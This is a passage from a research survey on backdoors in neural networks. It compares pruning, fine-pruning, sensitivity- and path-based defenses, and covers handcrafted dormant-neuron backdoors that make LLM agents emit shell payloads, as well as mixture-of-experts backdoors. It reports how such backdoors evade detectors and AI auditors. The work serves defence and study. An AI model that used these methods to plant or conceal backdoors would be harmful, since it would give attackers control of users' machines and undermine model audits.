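The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have any triggered inputs. Liu and colleagues prune only the last convolutional layer, because later layers respond to fewer, more specific features and pruning there affects the network's behavior more. A "neuron" in this layer is the whole output of one filter.

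The three small example networks from the start of this report show what the ranking can catch. Their clean inputs satisfy x1 + x2 = 1, and we can assume x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The dormant neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.9), then has an average output of 0. Each neuron in the rare combination, such as ReLU(x1 − 0.5), averages 0.125. The neuron that the trigger pushes to an unusual magnitude, ReLU(x1 + x2), averages 1. If these neurons were all in one layer, pruning would delete the dormant neuron first and the magnitude neuron last.

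The ranking is also somewhat arbitrary, except that an average of zero always means the neuron was silent on the clean images. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but the neuron's average is ten times higher. A neuron that outputs 10 on 1% of clean images and 0 on the rest has the same average as one that always outputs 0.1.

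Liu and colleagues observed three phases of pruning. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so deleting them changes nothing. The next ones respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and deleting them lowers the attack success rate without reducing clean accuracy. In the third phase, pruning removes neurons that clean inputs activate, and clean accuracy starts to fall.

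Liu and colleagues tested pruning on three backdoored networks. In the face recognizer, the trigger is a pair of sunglasses. In the speech recognizer, a noise pattern added to a recording of a spoken digit makes the network answer with the next digit. The traffic-sign network has the same kind of backdoor as in *BadNets*. In each network, the attack success rate dropped sharply after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, while clean accuracy was still close to its original value. A defender can't see that drop, because measuring it requires the trigger, so she has to prune until clean accuracy suffers. When they stopped at a loss of 4 percentage points in clean accuracy, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

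These results were strong early evidence for dormant neurons, though mainly in the face network. In the other two networks, some of the backdoor remained in neurons that pruning kept.

### Retraining after pruning

Liu and colleagues built a second set of backdoors that use the same neurons as normal behavior, and pruning alone no longer worked. In the face network, the attack success rate fell only after accuracy on clean inputs had dropped below 23%. They responded with fine-pruning, which prunes the network and then fine-tunes it by briefly continuing training on clean data. The table gives attack success rates.

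| Network | Backdoor | No defense | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | shares neurons | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | shares neurons | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | shares neurons | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points and took minutes, compared with days to train a large network from scratch.

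The two steps of the defense, pruning and fine-tuning, complement each other. A hidden neuron contributes v · ReLU(w · x + b) to the next layer. Training adjusts w in proportion to v · x when the neuron is on and doesn't change it when the neuron is off. It adjusts v in proportion to the neuron's output, which is zero when the neuron is off. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore can't change the weights into or out of a neuron that is off for every clean input, but pruning can delete the neuron. If the backdoor shares neurons with normal behavior, pruning can't delete them without harming accuracy, but fine-tuning on clean data can change their weights.

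The traffic-sign results fit this account well, since fine-tuning alone barely affected the ordinary backdoor but more than halved the shared one. The face results don't fit it, because fine-tuning alone completely removed the ordinary backdoor even though that network has the clearest dormant neurons. Either some of those neurons were not quite silent, or fine-tuning changed the earlier layers that feed them. Both explanations imply that the sunglasses backdoor depended partly on weights that clean faces also use.

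*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) cautions that a neuron's low impact on clean predictions makes it a candidate for pruning but does not show that a particular pruning rule removes the payload. This applies even to backdoors that an attacker places by hand in dormant neurons, which seem easy to prune.

### Later tests of pruning

Researchers still use fine-pruning as a standard comparison. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a typical current version for models that answer questions about images. The method tests pruning between 10% and 95% of the neurons, chooses the largest amount that lowers performance on clean data by no more than 2.5%, and then fine-tunes the model on 1,000 clean examples.

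Fine-pruning can still work very well. *TARE* (2026) compares nine defenses against fourteen separate installations of the same attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Fine-pruning at a rate of 40% met the success criterion in all fourteen and left an average attack success rate of about 1.4%. This is much better evidence of repeatability than a single network can give, but it covers only one attack on one dataset.

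Results on other tasks are worse. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of pruning levels from 10% to 90% on detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image. For three of the detectors, the attack success rate fell below 50% only after pruning passed 50%, 60% or 70%, and by then the detectors performed very badly on clean images. For backdoors that make objects disappear from the output, the attack success rate rose as pruning increased. This is probably because a damaged detector misses more objects anyway, which counts as a success for the attacker. *TARE* reports that a low attack success rate can also mean that the defense has ruined the network, because a network that has collapsed to guessing gives the attacker's answer no more often than any other.

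*Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) studies a network that generates molecules. After pruning 10% of the network and fine-tuning it, the attack success rate was 95%. The rate was 67% at 20% pruning and 54% at 30%, but at 30% the share of valid molecules on clean data had dropped to 86%. The attack success rate fell gradually along with clean quality, without the sharp drop that Liu and colleagues saw.

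*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a backdoor for image classifiers that the attacker activates after training by asking the owner to delete certain training data. Once activated, the backdoor survived a wide range of pruning. Its success rate dropped clearly only when clean accuracy had also fallen substantially.

The researchers who ran the last two tests had designed the attacks themselves, so they had little reason to tune the defense. The object-detection figures have a similar problem because they come from researchers proposing a rival defense. Even so, the same pattern appears across quite different tasks.

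Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, tested pruning on a backdoor that lets the attacker choose any target class for any image. A second network, the trigger generator, takes an image and the chosen class and adds a faint pattern that makes the classifier output that class. The attacker trains the two networks together so that the classifier stays accurate on clean images and outputs the chosen class on triggered ones. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training examples poisoned, the classifier was right on 94.3% of clean images and output the chosen class for essentially all triggered ones. A simpler attack that used a different fixed patch for each class succeeded on 48.7% of triggered images at the same poisoning rate.

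When Doan and colleagues pruned the neurons that were least active on clean data, the attack success rate fell considerably less than clean accuracy at every pruning level. They show this in a plot and describe only pruning, without fine-tuning. This makes it very unlikely that the backdoor sits in the least active neurons, but they didn't record which neurons the triggers excite, so the test doesn't show where it sits instead. Their attacker's control of the whole training process also matters, because it gives the classifier and the triggers many chances to adapt to each other.

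### A backdoor in the timing of events

In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed of these tests, using an unusual type of network called a spiking neural network. Each neuron in it adds up its input over time and emits a pulse, called a spike, only when the total passes a threshold. Such networks suit event cameras, which record each change in a pixel's brightness as a separate event with its own timestamp. The trigger changes only the timestamps, for example by squeezing all the events in a recording into a short burst. Each pixel still has the same number of events, so a defense that adds up the events over time cannot distinguish triggered recordings from clean ones.

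The backdoor is also clean-label, meaning the attacker adds the trigger only to training examples that already belong to the target class and never changes a label. Inspecting the labels therefore can't expose the attack. One version reached a 100% attack success rate on a digit dataset after altering 59 of its 60,000 training recordings.

Riaño and colleagues trained two network designs on three datasets, three times each. They ranked the neurons in the layer before the output by how often they fired on 2,000 clean recordings, then deleted them, least active first, until clean accuracy had dropped by 4 points, the same limit Liu and colleagues used. In three of the six combinations, the attack success rate did not change. In the other three it fell by 12, 25 and 28 points, but with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27 points, so differences between training runs could account for much of the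 drop.

They explain this by saying that clean-label poisoning doesn't alter the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with the neurons that clean inputs already use. They didn't measure this, and the argument is incomplete because Gu and colleagues also poisoned only the training data, yet their networks still developed neurons devoted to the trigger. The unchanged labels could explain the difference, because the network sees the trigger only alongside genuine examples of the target class. Testing that would require training the same networks with the same trigger and changed labels, then comparing the neurons.

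Riaño and colleagues left out the fine-tuning step and expected that it would restore clean accuracy without removing the backdoor. The earlier results give reason to doubt this. If the trigger shares neurons with normal behavior, fine-tuning, rather than pruning, should remove the backdoor, as it did for the shared-neuron backdoors in the face and traffic-sign models.

Riaño and colleagues also applied spectral signatures to firing rates from the layer they had pruned. This method takes all the training examples of one class, finds the direction in which their activations vary most, and looks for examples that lie far out along it. With the burst trigger, it found all the poisoned examples in two of the six combinations at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In one of those two, pruning the neurons that are quiet on clean data had left the attack success rate unchanged, even though the trigger clearly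 changed the layer's firing rates. The backdoor there seems to depend on unusual rates or unusual combinations of firing among neurons that are also active on clean data.

### Larger outputs from busy neurons

Liu and colleagues had anticipated this possibility. They pointed out that a ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so a network can encode a backdoor in how strongly a neuron responds. They also noted that a trigger could work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs excite.

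Several groups have since measured how much more strongly neurons activate on triggered inputs. As an earlier section described, Cheng and colleagues found that the neurons most important to the backdoor had much larger outputs on triggered images. *CatchBackdoor* (2021), a method that searches along chains of neurons, also reports significantly higher activation values on triggered inputs. *PBP* (2024) describes the same kind of shift in malware classifiers, where the neurons most responsible for the backdoor behave differently on malware samples with and without the trigger.

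*Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) adds that the same trigger moves an internal layer's activations in similar directions across different test images, so the triggered images as a group sit apart from the clean ones. In a classifier trained without the backdoor, the same trigger produces an almost negligible gap. Adding any pattern to an image changes some activations, so the clean classifier provides a baseline for how much of the change comes from the trigger pattern alone.

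In *BadActs*, Yi, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) use such a shift to defend text models. They estimate the distribution of each neuron's output on clean text and find the narrowest range for each neuron that preserves performance on clean text. They then score each new text by how far its activations stray from the clean distributions. If the score is high, they pull the abnormal values back into these ranges. The method resembles the range monitors discussed earlier, but its ranges are as narrow as clean performance allows, whereas those monitors use the lowest and highest recorded values.

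These findings all fit the magnitude kind of rarity, but like the measurements by Cheng and colleagues, they don't rule out dormant neurons turning on. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to report how often each neuron is inactive on clean data, as well as its average activation.

### Pruning by sensitivity

Defenders can also identify suspicious neurons by their sensitivity to small changes, rather than by their inactivity on clean inputs. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, change every neuron slightly and look for the neurons whose changes most harm the network's performance on clean data.

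The procedure, which *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (2022) also summarizes, works on whole neurons. A neuron with incoming weights w and bias b gets two small numbers, δ and ξ, and its weighted sum becomes

(1 + δ) w · x + (1 + ξ) b.

An optimizer then searches for the values of δ and ξ, for all neurons at once and within a limit ε, that most increase the network's errors on clean data. Wu and Wang tried this on three CIFAR-10 classifiers, one without a backdoor and two with backdoors. The backdoored networks made more errors than the other one at every value of ε. To remove the backdoor, the defender gives each neuron a mask, a number that scales its weights, and adjusts the masks so that the network remains accurate even under the worst perturbation. The defender then deletes the neurons with low masks, which are the sensitive ones.

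The small network with a dormant neuron, x1 − x2 − 40 · ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.9), shows why this can find a backdoor without the trigger. On clean data x1 + x2 is always 1, so the neuron's sum is −0.9 and it stays off. Setting δ to +0.35 and ξ to −0.35 raises the sum to 1.35 − 1.235 = 0.115, so the neuron turns on and its outgoing weight of −40 subtracts 4.6 from the output. The network then rejects every clean input, whereas small changes to an ordinary neuron would do far less.

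Sensitivity therefore doesn't distinguish between the kinds of rarity. The perturbation can activate a dormant neuron, as here, or push a busy neuron to a value that only the trigger would normally produce. The method therefore applies more widely than ranking neurons by inactivity, but we can't tell from its success on a network which kind of neuron the backdoor used.

The method also depends heavily on its settings. In the example, the dormant neuron turns on only if ε exceeds about 0.31, whereas the limit in the vision-language comparison above is 0.012. Deep networks need a smaller ε because small changes in many early neurons can add up, but a defender has no simple way to know how much is enough. In the *TARE* comparison, sensitivity-based pruning met the success criterion in only 3 of the 14 networks, and the average attack success rate afterwards was still 51%. The rules allowed clean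 accuracy to fall by at most two points, and under that limit the method pruned too few neurons. Fine-pruning succeeded on all 14 networks, but it also retrains the network, which may explain much of its success, so the comparison doesn't settle which pruning criterion is better.

### Contributions along active paths

Høyheim and colleagues start from the data that flow through a neural network rather than from individual neurons. Their network is an intrusion detector that reads summary records of computer network connections and labels each one benign or malicious. It has 121 inputs, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights.

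Høyheim and colleagues planted two backdoors. Every data packet carries a time-to-live value, which limits how many more machines may pass the packet on, and each record lists the highest and lowest value in the connection. In the clean data, the highest value is always between 62 and 64. The first trigger sets the highest value to 66, and the second sets the highest to 66 and the lowest to 61. They put the trigger in 1% of the records, split evenly between benign and malicious, and relabeled the triggered malicious records as benign. They chose these features because an attacker can easily control them by altering the packets.

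To find the backdoor, they calculate how much each input feature contributes to each prediction. For a given activation pattern the network is linear, and the contribution of a feature is its slope in that linear function multiplied by its value:

contribution of feature j = β_j · x_j,

where β_j adds up the effect of all the active paths that start at feature j. In the small network with the dormant neuron, the clean input (0.6, 0.4) gives contributions of 0.6 and −0.4. At the triggered input (1, 0.95) the network computes 76 − 39·x1 − 41·x2, so the contributions are −39 and −38.95. The trigger can be modest in size and still stand out clearly in the contributions, because waking one neuron changes the slopes.

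The detection procedure first computes all 121 contributions for every record that the network labels benign, because a backdoor would hide attacks among these records. It then compresses each record's contributions into a few coordinates and runs a clustering algorithm to find dense groups of similar records. Finally, it treats the largest group as normal and, for each other group, lists the features whose average contributions differ most from those in the largest group. An analyst then looks at the actual values of those features.

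With the first trigger, the algorithm found two main groups. The larger held 38,642 records, only three of which contained the trigger. The smaller held 3,233 records, all with a highest time-to-live value of 66, and this feature differed most between the groups. With the second trigger, the separation was weaker. The smaller group again contained only triggered records, 3,143 of them, but another 430 ended up in the larger group, so about 12% of the triggered records looked normal by this measure. The differences in contributions were also smaller, and Høyheim and colleagues note that the method might work less well on triggers that involve several features.

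To remove the backdoor, they record which weights are active for each record and count how often each complete set of active weights occurs. Each complete set corresponds to one activation pattern as this report uses the term. They keep only the patterns that a group uses more than 50 times, because over thousands of records both groups might use almost every weight at some point. Then they set to zero the weights that run from the trigger feature into the first hidden layer along the triggered group's usual paths. This requires no retraining. The table shows how much malicious traffic the network recognized.

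| Trigger | Clean, before removal | Clean, after removal | Triggered, before removal | Triggered, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value set to 66 | 91.34% | 90.91% | 5.19% | 90.91% |
| Highest set to 66, lowest to 61 | 90.91% | 90.91% | 0.00% | 90.48% |

The repair is very effective and barely affects performance on clean inputs, perhaps partly because this network hardly needs the time-to-live values. Cutting the weights from a feature reduces its influence on all predictions, including those for clean inputs. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove weights that the network uses for legitimate data. If an attacker hid the trigger in a feature that the detector relies on, cutting that feature's weights would probably hurt performance more.

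The method's main limitation is that it needs data that already contain the trigger. Someone who trained a network on a downloaded, poisoned dataset and kept the data has such records. Someone who downloads a finished network and has only clean data can't use this method, but can still prune by silence or sensitivity. Clustering can also fail when triggered examples are available. Riaño and colleagues applied a related method, which clusters the activations of the layer before the output, to data that included the poisoned recordings. With the burst trigger, it detected none of them in any of the six combinations.

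The evidence is also narrow. Høyheim and colleagues used one dataset of simulated attacks, planted both backdoors themselves, and compared their method with no other defense. Their triggers use a value, 66, that never occurs in the clean records, so anyone with trusted clean data could have flagged it by checking the range of each input, without examining the network. A trigger made of an unusual combination of ordinary values would be a harder and more informative test.

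### Which kind of rarity the results support

| Result | Kind of rarity it supports | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger-only neurons in the traffic-sign network of Gu and colleagues | dormant neuron | averages for one layer; clean signs could turn the neurons on after scaling |
| Pruning by Liu and colleagues | dormant neuron for faces, partly for speech and traffic signs | fine-tuning alone also removed the face backdoor |
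| Backdoors that survive pruning, from Doan and colleagues and Riaño and colleagues | rare combination or unusual magnitude | neither group identified the neurons responsible |
| Shifted activations in Cheng and colleagues and Yi and colleagues | unusual magnitude | a dormant neuron turning on also produces a shift |
| Sensitivity in Wu and Wang | none in particular | the test reacts to all three kinds |
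| Active paths in Høyheim and colleagues | rare combination together with unusual magnitude | no figures for how often clean records share the triggered patterns |

Dormant neurons appear most clearly when the attacker used a fixed, visible trigger, changed the labels, and did nothing else to shape the network. They seem to be a common but not inevitable result of training on poisoned data, since Liu and colleagues avoided them by training differently. A defender can still try pruning first, because it takes little compute and sometimes removes the backdoor, but the backdoor may well survive.

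The evidence for rare combinations is the weakest, and is mostly inferred from cases where the quiet neurons turned out not to matter. A direct test would record the full activation pattern of each triggered input and count how many clean inputs produce the same pattern, or the same states in the few neurons that matter. None of these researchers report that count, although the removal step of the active-path method collects most of the data for it.

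## Backdoors built on purpose in unused parts of a network

In the pruning experiments, researchers tried to find where training had put the backdoor in a finished network. Other researchers choose the location themselves. They change a few neurons or modules that are barely active on clean data, leave most of the network alone, and test whether the hidden behavior works. If it does, they have proved that a rarely used part can carry a backdoor. This is much weaker evidence about ordinary training on poisoned data, which can spread the same behavior over every weight.

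### Seven neurons in a language model

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft plant backdoors in language models that work as agents, meaning that a program runs some of the text they write as commands, for example in a terminal. A command of only a few tokens (words or pieces of words) can download and run a script, so even a short payload can give an attacker control of the user's machine. In the main tests, the payload was a harmless command that prints a marker. The paper assumes an attacker who can change the model's weights before someone deploys it, either by uploading an altered copy to a public site or as an employee with write access.

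The edited neurons sit in the last layer that has neurons of this kind. Each one receives a list of numbers h from the earlier layers and computes

a(h) = silu(g · h) × (u · h),

where g and u are two sets of weights. It then multiplies a third set of weights, d, by a(h) and adds the result to the numbers that determine the next token. The function silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth relative of ReLU. For example, silu(5) is about 4.97 and silu(−5) is about −0.03. The sum g · h therefore acts as a gate, though a closed gate still lets a little through.

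The design uses one neuron for each token of the payload. The first neuron responds when the text contains the trigger, the second when it contains both the trigger and the first payload token, and so on. Each neuron has its own guard, and the token written at one step helps satisfy the guard at the next. The network therefore produces the payload over several passes, and no single activation pattern contains all of it.

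Zeng and colleagues call neurons dormant if suppressing them barely changes the model's predictions on benign text. They chose which neurons to edit from the 256 that contribute least to the layer's output on such text, so the edited neurons were also dormant in the usual sense of contributing little. The models had many dormant neurons. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an agent model with 8 billion weights and more than 12,000 neurons in this layer, they suppressed 128 neurons at once, and the average KL divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions, stayed below 0.001. By a standard inequality, this means that probabilities shifted by at most √(0.001/2) on average, or about 2.2 percentage points.

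The table gives the results when the trigger was a string in the agent's own output or in the output of its tools.

| Model | Neurons edited | Recorded runs used to fit the edit | Triggered contexts with the full payload | Benign contexts with the full payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | none |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | none |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | none |
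| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | none |

These figures come from recorded contexts, where the test supplied the correct earlier part of the payload at each step and checked whether the model predicted the next token. The model never had to produce the command unaided. When Zeng and colleagues let the edited Nemotron write freely, it still produced the payload on about 99% of triggered runs. But for one of the two trigger types, the payload also appeared in 0.14% of benign runs, about three of 2,169, so "None" in the table applies only to the recorded contexts. Zeng and colleagues report no free-running test for Qwen.

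The choice of trigger also affects how to interpret the results. This experiment used strings that already occurred in about half of the agent's runs, such as "yml" for Nemotron and "django", the name of a web framework, for Qwen. Contexts without the string counted as benign. A real attacker would want a much rarer trigger, because users of this Nemotron would often encounter the payload. The other type of trigger, a fixed sentence added to the user's request ("This task is for Livia."), is closer to a realistic attack and worked just as well on Nemotron.

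Zeng and colleagues prove that one neuron per token is enough if, among other conditions, a linear test on h can separate each payload step from benign text and from the other steps. To check how realistic this condition is, they trained linear classifiers on the numbers that enter the last layer of the unedited models. The classifiers distinguished triggered from benign contexts with more than 96% accuracy in all three models. Some of that accuracy may come from the text around the trigger, because a classifier given only the text before the trigger also beat chance. The neurons may therefore be responding partly to the kind of task.

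The proof and the classifiers suggest that an unedited model has already computed most of what is needed to detect the trigger before its last layer runs. The guard is then a single linear inequality in h, as simple as the one in the three-line logic bomb. But as a condition on the original text, the guard depends on the computation in every earlier layer, so anyone trying to solve for the trigger has to deal with all of them.

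Ordinary tests are unlikely to expose the edit. On 88 command-line tasks, with one attempt each, the clean Qwen model solved 41 and each of the two edited versions solved 37. That gap could easily be due to chance, and a customer would have no clean version to compare with.

The main results start from weights that the researchers calculated directly and then refined. When they instead started from the dormant neurons' original weights and trained only those neurons, the attack success rate on new tasks was between 78% and 98%. So gradient descent, the usual training method, can build a backdoor in dormant neurons without calculated starting weights when it is limited to them. The mixed results of pruning suggest that it often doesn't put the backdoor there when it can change the whole network.

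Similar constructions exist for image classifiers. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) edited weights directly to connect otherwise unused neurons to the output. Their attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time, and the networks lost about 3% in accuracy.

### Finding the edit in the weights

For one neuron to force a particular token, it must outweigh everything else the network contributes to that prediction, which takes large weights. The dormant neuron in the small network likewise has an outgoing weight of 40, while the honest rule needs only weights of 1. Zeng and colleagues relied on this need for large weights to build a detector that reads the last layer's weights and needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model.

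The detector combines five measurements. Some detect neurons whose weights are unusually large or small for the layer. Others detect neurons whose g and u point in nearly the same direction, or whose output weights d line up with one token, because the construction produces both. An AI model's analysis of the edited networks suggested two of the five. On its own, each measurement caught 71% to 86% of the edited models in the test set and wrongly flagged 10% to 45% of the clean ones. Together they flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones.

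The test set had only 35 edited and 31 clean models, so the second figure means three false alarms, and the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 25%. All the edited models came from the same method applied to the same three base models, and the detector had trained on close relatives of those in the test. Like REANIMATOR, which relies on models of known malware code, the detector might miss a backdoor built another way.

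A false-positive rate of 9.7% would also be awkward for a site that hosts models. If one upload in a thousand had this edit, the detector would flag about 97 clean models for each edited one, and someone would have to examine each flagged model by hand, much as with the Android apps.

Zeng and colleagues also tested AI systems as auditors, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each auditor received one complete model at a time and had two hours to inspect its weights and run it. The auditors had no clean copy and no hint about the trigger, the payload or the location of the edit. They had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

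| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra flagged 73% of the edited models with only one false alarm, but it never judged a model clean and reached no verdict on almost all the clean ones. Opus 5.5 reached a verdict on nearly every model, but it judged 47 edited models clean. Both auditors had far fewer false alarms than the detector with five measurements, but they missed more edits.

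In an earlier trial that looked more successful, a Claude Opus 5 auditor found all seven edited neurons in Nemotron and recovered the payload. However, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions included an example that happened to name the location of one of those neurons. In the same trial, another session examined the unedited Nemotron and mistook a normal feature of language models for tampering.

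Zeng and colleagues left open how pruning affects the payload. Pruning seems likely to work in principle, because the edited neurons have little effect on benign text and a defender can apparently delete more than a hundred neurons in this layer with little harm to the model. But the outcome depends on how the defender ranks the neurons, because the edit makes the output weights large, and a slightly open gate multiplied by a large weight can make a neuron look more active than its neighbors.

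Pruning and detectors that examine a network's weights don't help if the backdoor isn't in the weights. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes a trigger detector that is built into the network's architecture and has no trainable weights, so it survives even complete retraining. In the paper's user study, developers identified such components as suspicious in only 37% of cases.

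### Networks that choose a path

In most networks, the computer does nearly the same arithmetic whichever activation pattern occurs. Mixture-of-experts models are different. Some of their layers contain several alternative blocks of neurons, which engineers call experts, and a small component called the router scores the experts for each token. Only the few with the highest scores run. The layer's output is their weighted sum,

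output = Σ α_i E_i(q), summed over the chosen experts,

where q is the layer's input for that token, E_i(q) is what expert i computes from it, and α_i is the weight that the router gives to that expert. The others do not run at all, which saves computation.

Routing between experts is much closer to an `if` statement than a ReLU is. Mixtral, a widely used open model, has eight experts per layer and runs two of them for each token, so there are 28 possible pairs for each token in each layer. Routing can also make the output jump, which a ReLU cannot do, because when two experts swap places at the cutoff, one's contribution replaces the other's.

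Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *BADMOE*, planted a backdoor in a mixture-of-experts model. They placed it in two experts in the same layer that the model seldom uses for text from the target task. The trigger is a pair of tokens that the model's router already tended to send to those experts. They then trained the two experts and the attention modules, which pass information between tokens, on poisoned data. They kept the router frozen, although *Lazare, veni foras* describes the attack as modifying it.

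The experiments covered Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE, with 1% of the training examples poisoned. One payload made the model begin its answer with an insult. Averaged over three training runs, the attack success rate for this payload was between 97.8% and 100%. The weakest result was for sorting tweets by emotion, where the rate was 61.6% in Mixtral and varied widely between runs. Performance on clean inputs stayed close to that of models trained the same way without poisoned examples. On 2,464 inputs without the trigger, DeepSeek-MoE produced the insult once and the other two models never did.

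To measure how rarely the path is used, Wang and colleagues ran 500 prompts through each backdoored model, with and without the trigger. They recorded how often the router chose each of the two experts and how large each expert's output was when chosen.

| Model and expert | Tokens sent to it, clean | Tokens sent to it, triggered | Output size, clean | Output size, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
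| Mixtral, expert 5 | 19.6% | 22.8% | 0.66 | 1.31 |
| Mixtral, expert 7 | 22.4% | 21.0% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| OLMoE, expert 7 | 1.9% | 7.8% | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| OLMoE, expert 14 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-MoE, expert 22 | 2.8% | 3.2% | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-MoE, expert 45 | 3.0% | 7.6% | 0.30 | 4.57 |

The two experts that carry the backdoor are little used in OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE. In Mixtral they handle about a fifth of all tokens even without the trigger, compared with a quarter for an average expert, so it makes little sense to call them dormant. These percentages change little when the trigger is present, partly because they cover whole prompts and the trigger is only two tokens. The backdoor combines this unusual routing with unusually large outputs from one of the two experts in each model. For expert 45 in DeepSeek-MoE, the trigger increases the output about fifteenfold.

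An expert that carries a backdoor can be rarely used in one task and heavily used in another. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues chose two OLMoE experts that the router picked for only 4% and 10% of tokens when the model followed general instructions, the target task. When the model summarized conversations, the same two experts were the most used in the layer, with 72% and 55% of tokens. The backdoor worked on 499 of 500 triggered instructions, and the summaries were as good as before. A defender who looked for rarely used experts by measuring usage on conversations would have ranked these two as the least suspicious.

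The attack also works in heavily used experts, though little-used ones seem to make it more reliable. When the researchers planted the insult in the most used experts, the attack succeeded 84.5% of the time in Mixtral, compared with 97.8% for the least used, and 94.7% of the time in OLMoE, compared with 99.5%. For a backdoor in news classification, the most used experts did slightly better than the least used in Mixtral and slightly worse in OLMoE.

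Wang and colleagues tested whether a defender with a trusted copy of the original Mixtral model could use the route as evidence of a backdoor. They scored each signal by the probability that a backdoored case ranks above a harmlessly fine-tuned one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Changes in routing scored 0.43 and 0.49. Changes in the size of the experts' outputs scored 0.88 and caught 55% of the backdoored cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. They didn't run this audit on OLMoE, where the carriers are much rarer and the result might differ. The trusted copy also made it easy to see which two experts had changed, but the changes were about as large as those from harmless fine-tuning.

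One defense deleted every expert that received less than a set share of its layer's tokens. In Mixtral the threshold was 25%, the average share, so the defense deleted every expert used less than average. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% in both Mixtral and OLMoE, but Mixtral's accuracy in classifying products dropped from 75% to 46%, and OLMoE could hardly summarize any more. A gentler defense kept all the experts but routed tokens away from the few least used. It reduced quality less but left an attack success rate of 18% in Mixtral and 0.5% in OLMoE.

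Other attacks interfere with the router's choice. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, select the experts that react most strongly to the trigger during training, rather than the least used ones, and restrict triggered inputs to those experts. They report attack success rates of up to 100%. The attack requires something to recognize the trigger and change the routing while the model runs. When Wang and colleagues tested an adapted version with the ordinary router, its success rate never exceeded 16%. They were evaluating a rival to their own method, but the low rate is plausible because the trained behavior sits on a route that the model doesn't take by itself. *Trigger the Straggler* (2026) describes a third approach, poisoning the router so that a trigger redirects text to experts the attacker chooses.

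### Forcing the path

Malware analysts can skip a guard condition they can't solve and run the code behind it. Similarly, a tester can override the router in a mixture-of-experts model and send clean text to a suspicious expert. Wang and colleagues tried this. They also ran the reverse experiment, disabling the experts that carry the backdoor when the trigger is present. Each entry in the table is the number of inputs, out of 200, that produced the hidden behavior.

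| Input | Intervention | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | none | 196 | 198 | 199 |
| Triggered | carriers get their original weights back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triggered | carriers' outputs set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triggered | other experts get their original weights back | 196 | 198 | 199 |
| Clean | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | router forced to choose the carriers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

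The carriers are necessary, because the behavior disappears when they are disabled and disabling the same number of other experts makes no difference. But sending clean text to the carriers does not produce the behavior. In a program, the code behind a guard usually does the same thing however the program reached it. An expert's output depends on its input, which contains no sign of the trigger when the text is clean. The retrained attention modules may also help carry the trigger's signal, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The result resembles forcing a program into the branch that holds an encrypted malware payload, although the backdoor is not encrypted.

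This is a problem for forced execution as a search method. The first three tests in the table need triggered inputs, so a defender without the trigger can run only the last one, which found nothing in a model known to have a backdoor. The forced routing kept the experts' total weight in the layer's output unchanged. A tester could also scale up the experts' outputs, which might reveal more because the trigger itself makes some of those outputs much larger.

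A related difficulty arises in ordinary networks, because a tester who forces a neuron on must also choose a realistic value for it, which isn't needed when forcing a program down a branch. For example, the small network with the dormant neuron outputs x1 − x2 − 40 · ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.9). At the clean input (0.6, 0.4), the neuron's sum is −0.9. If the tester forces the neuron to pass this sum through unchanged, the network outputs 0.2 + 36 = 36.2 and strongly accepts the input, although the real payload is to reject. No input can produce this behavior, because the neuron never passes on a negative number. If the tester instead sets the neuron's output to a value it could really have, such as 0.05, the network outputs 0.2 − 2 = −1.8 and rejects.

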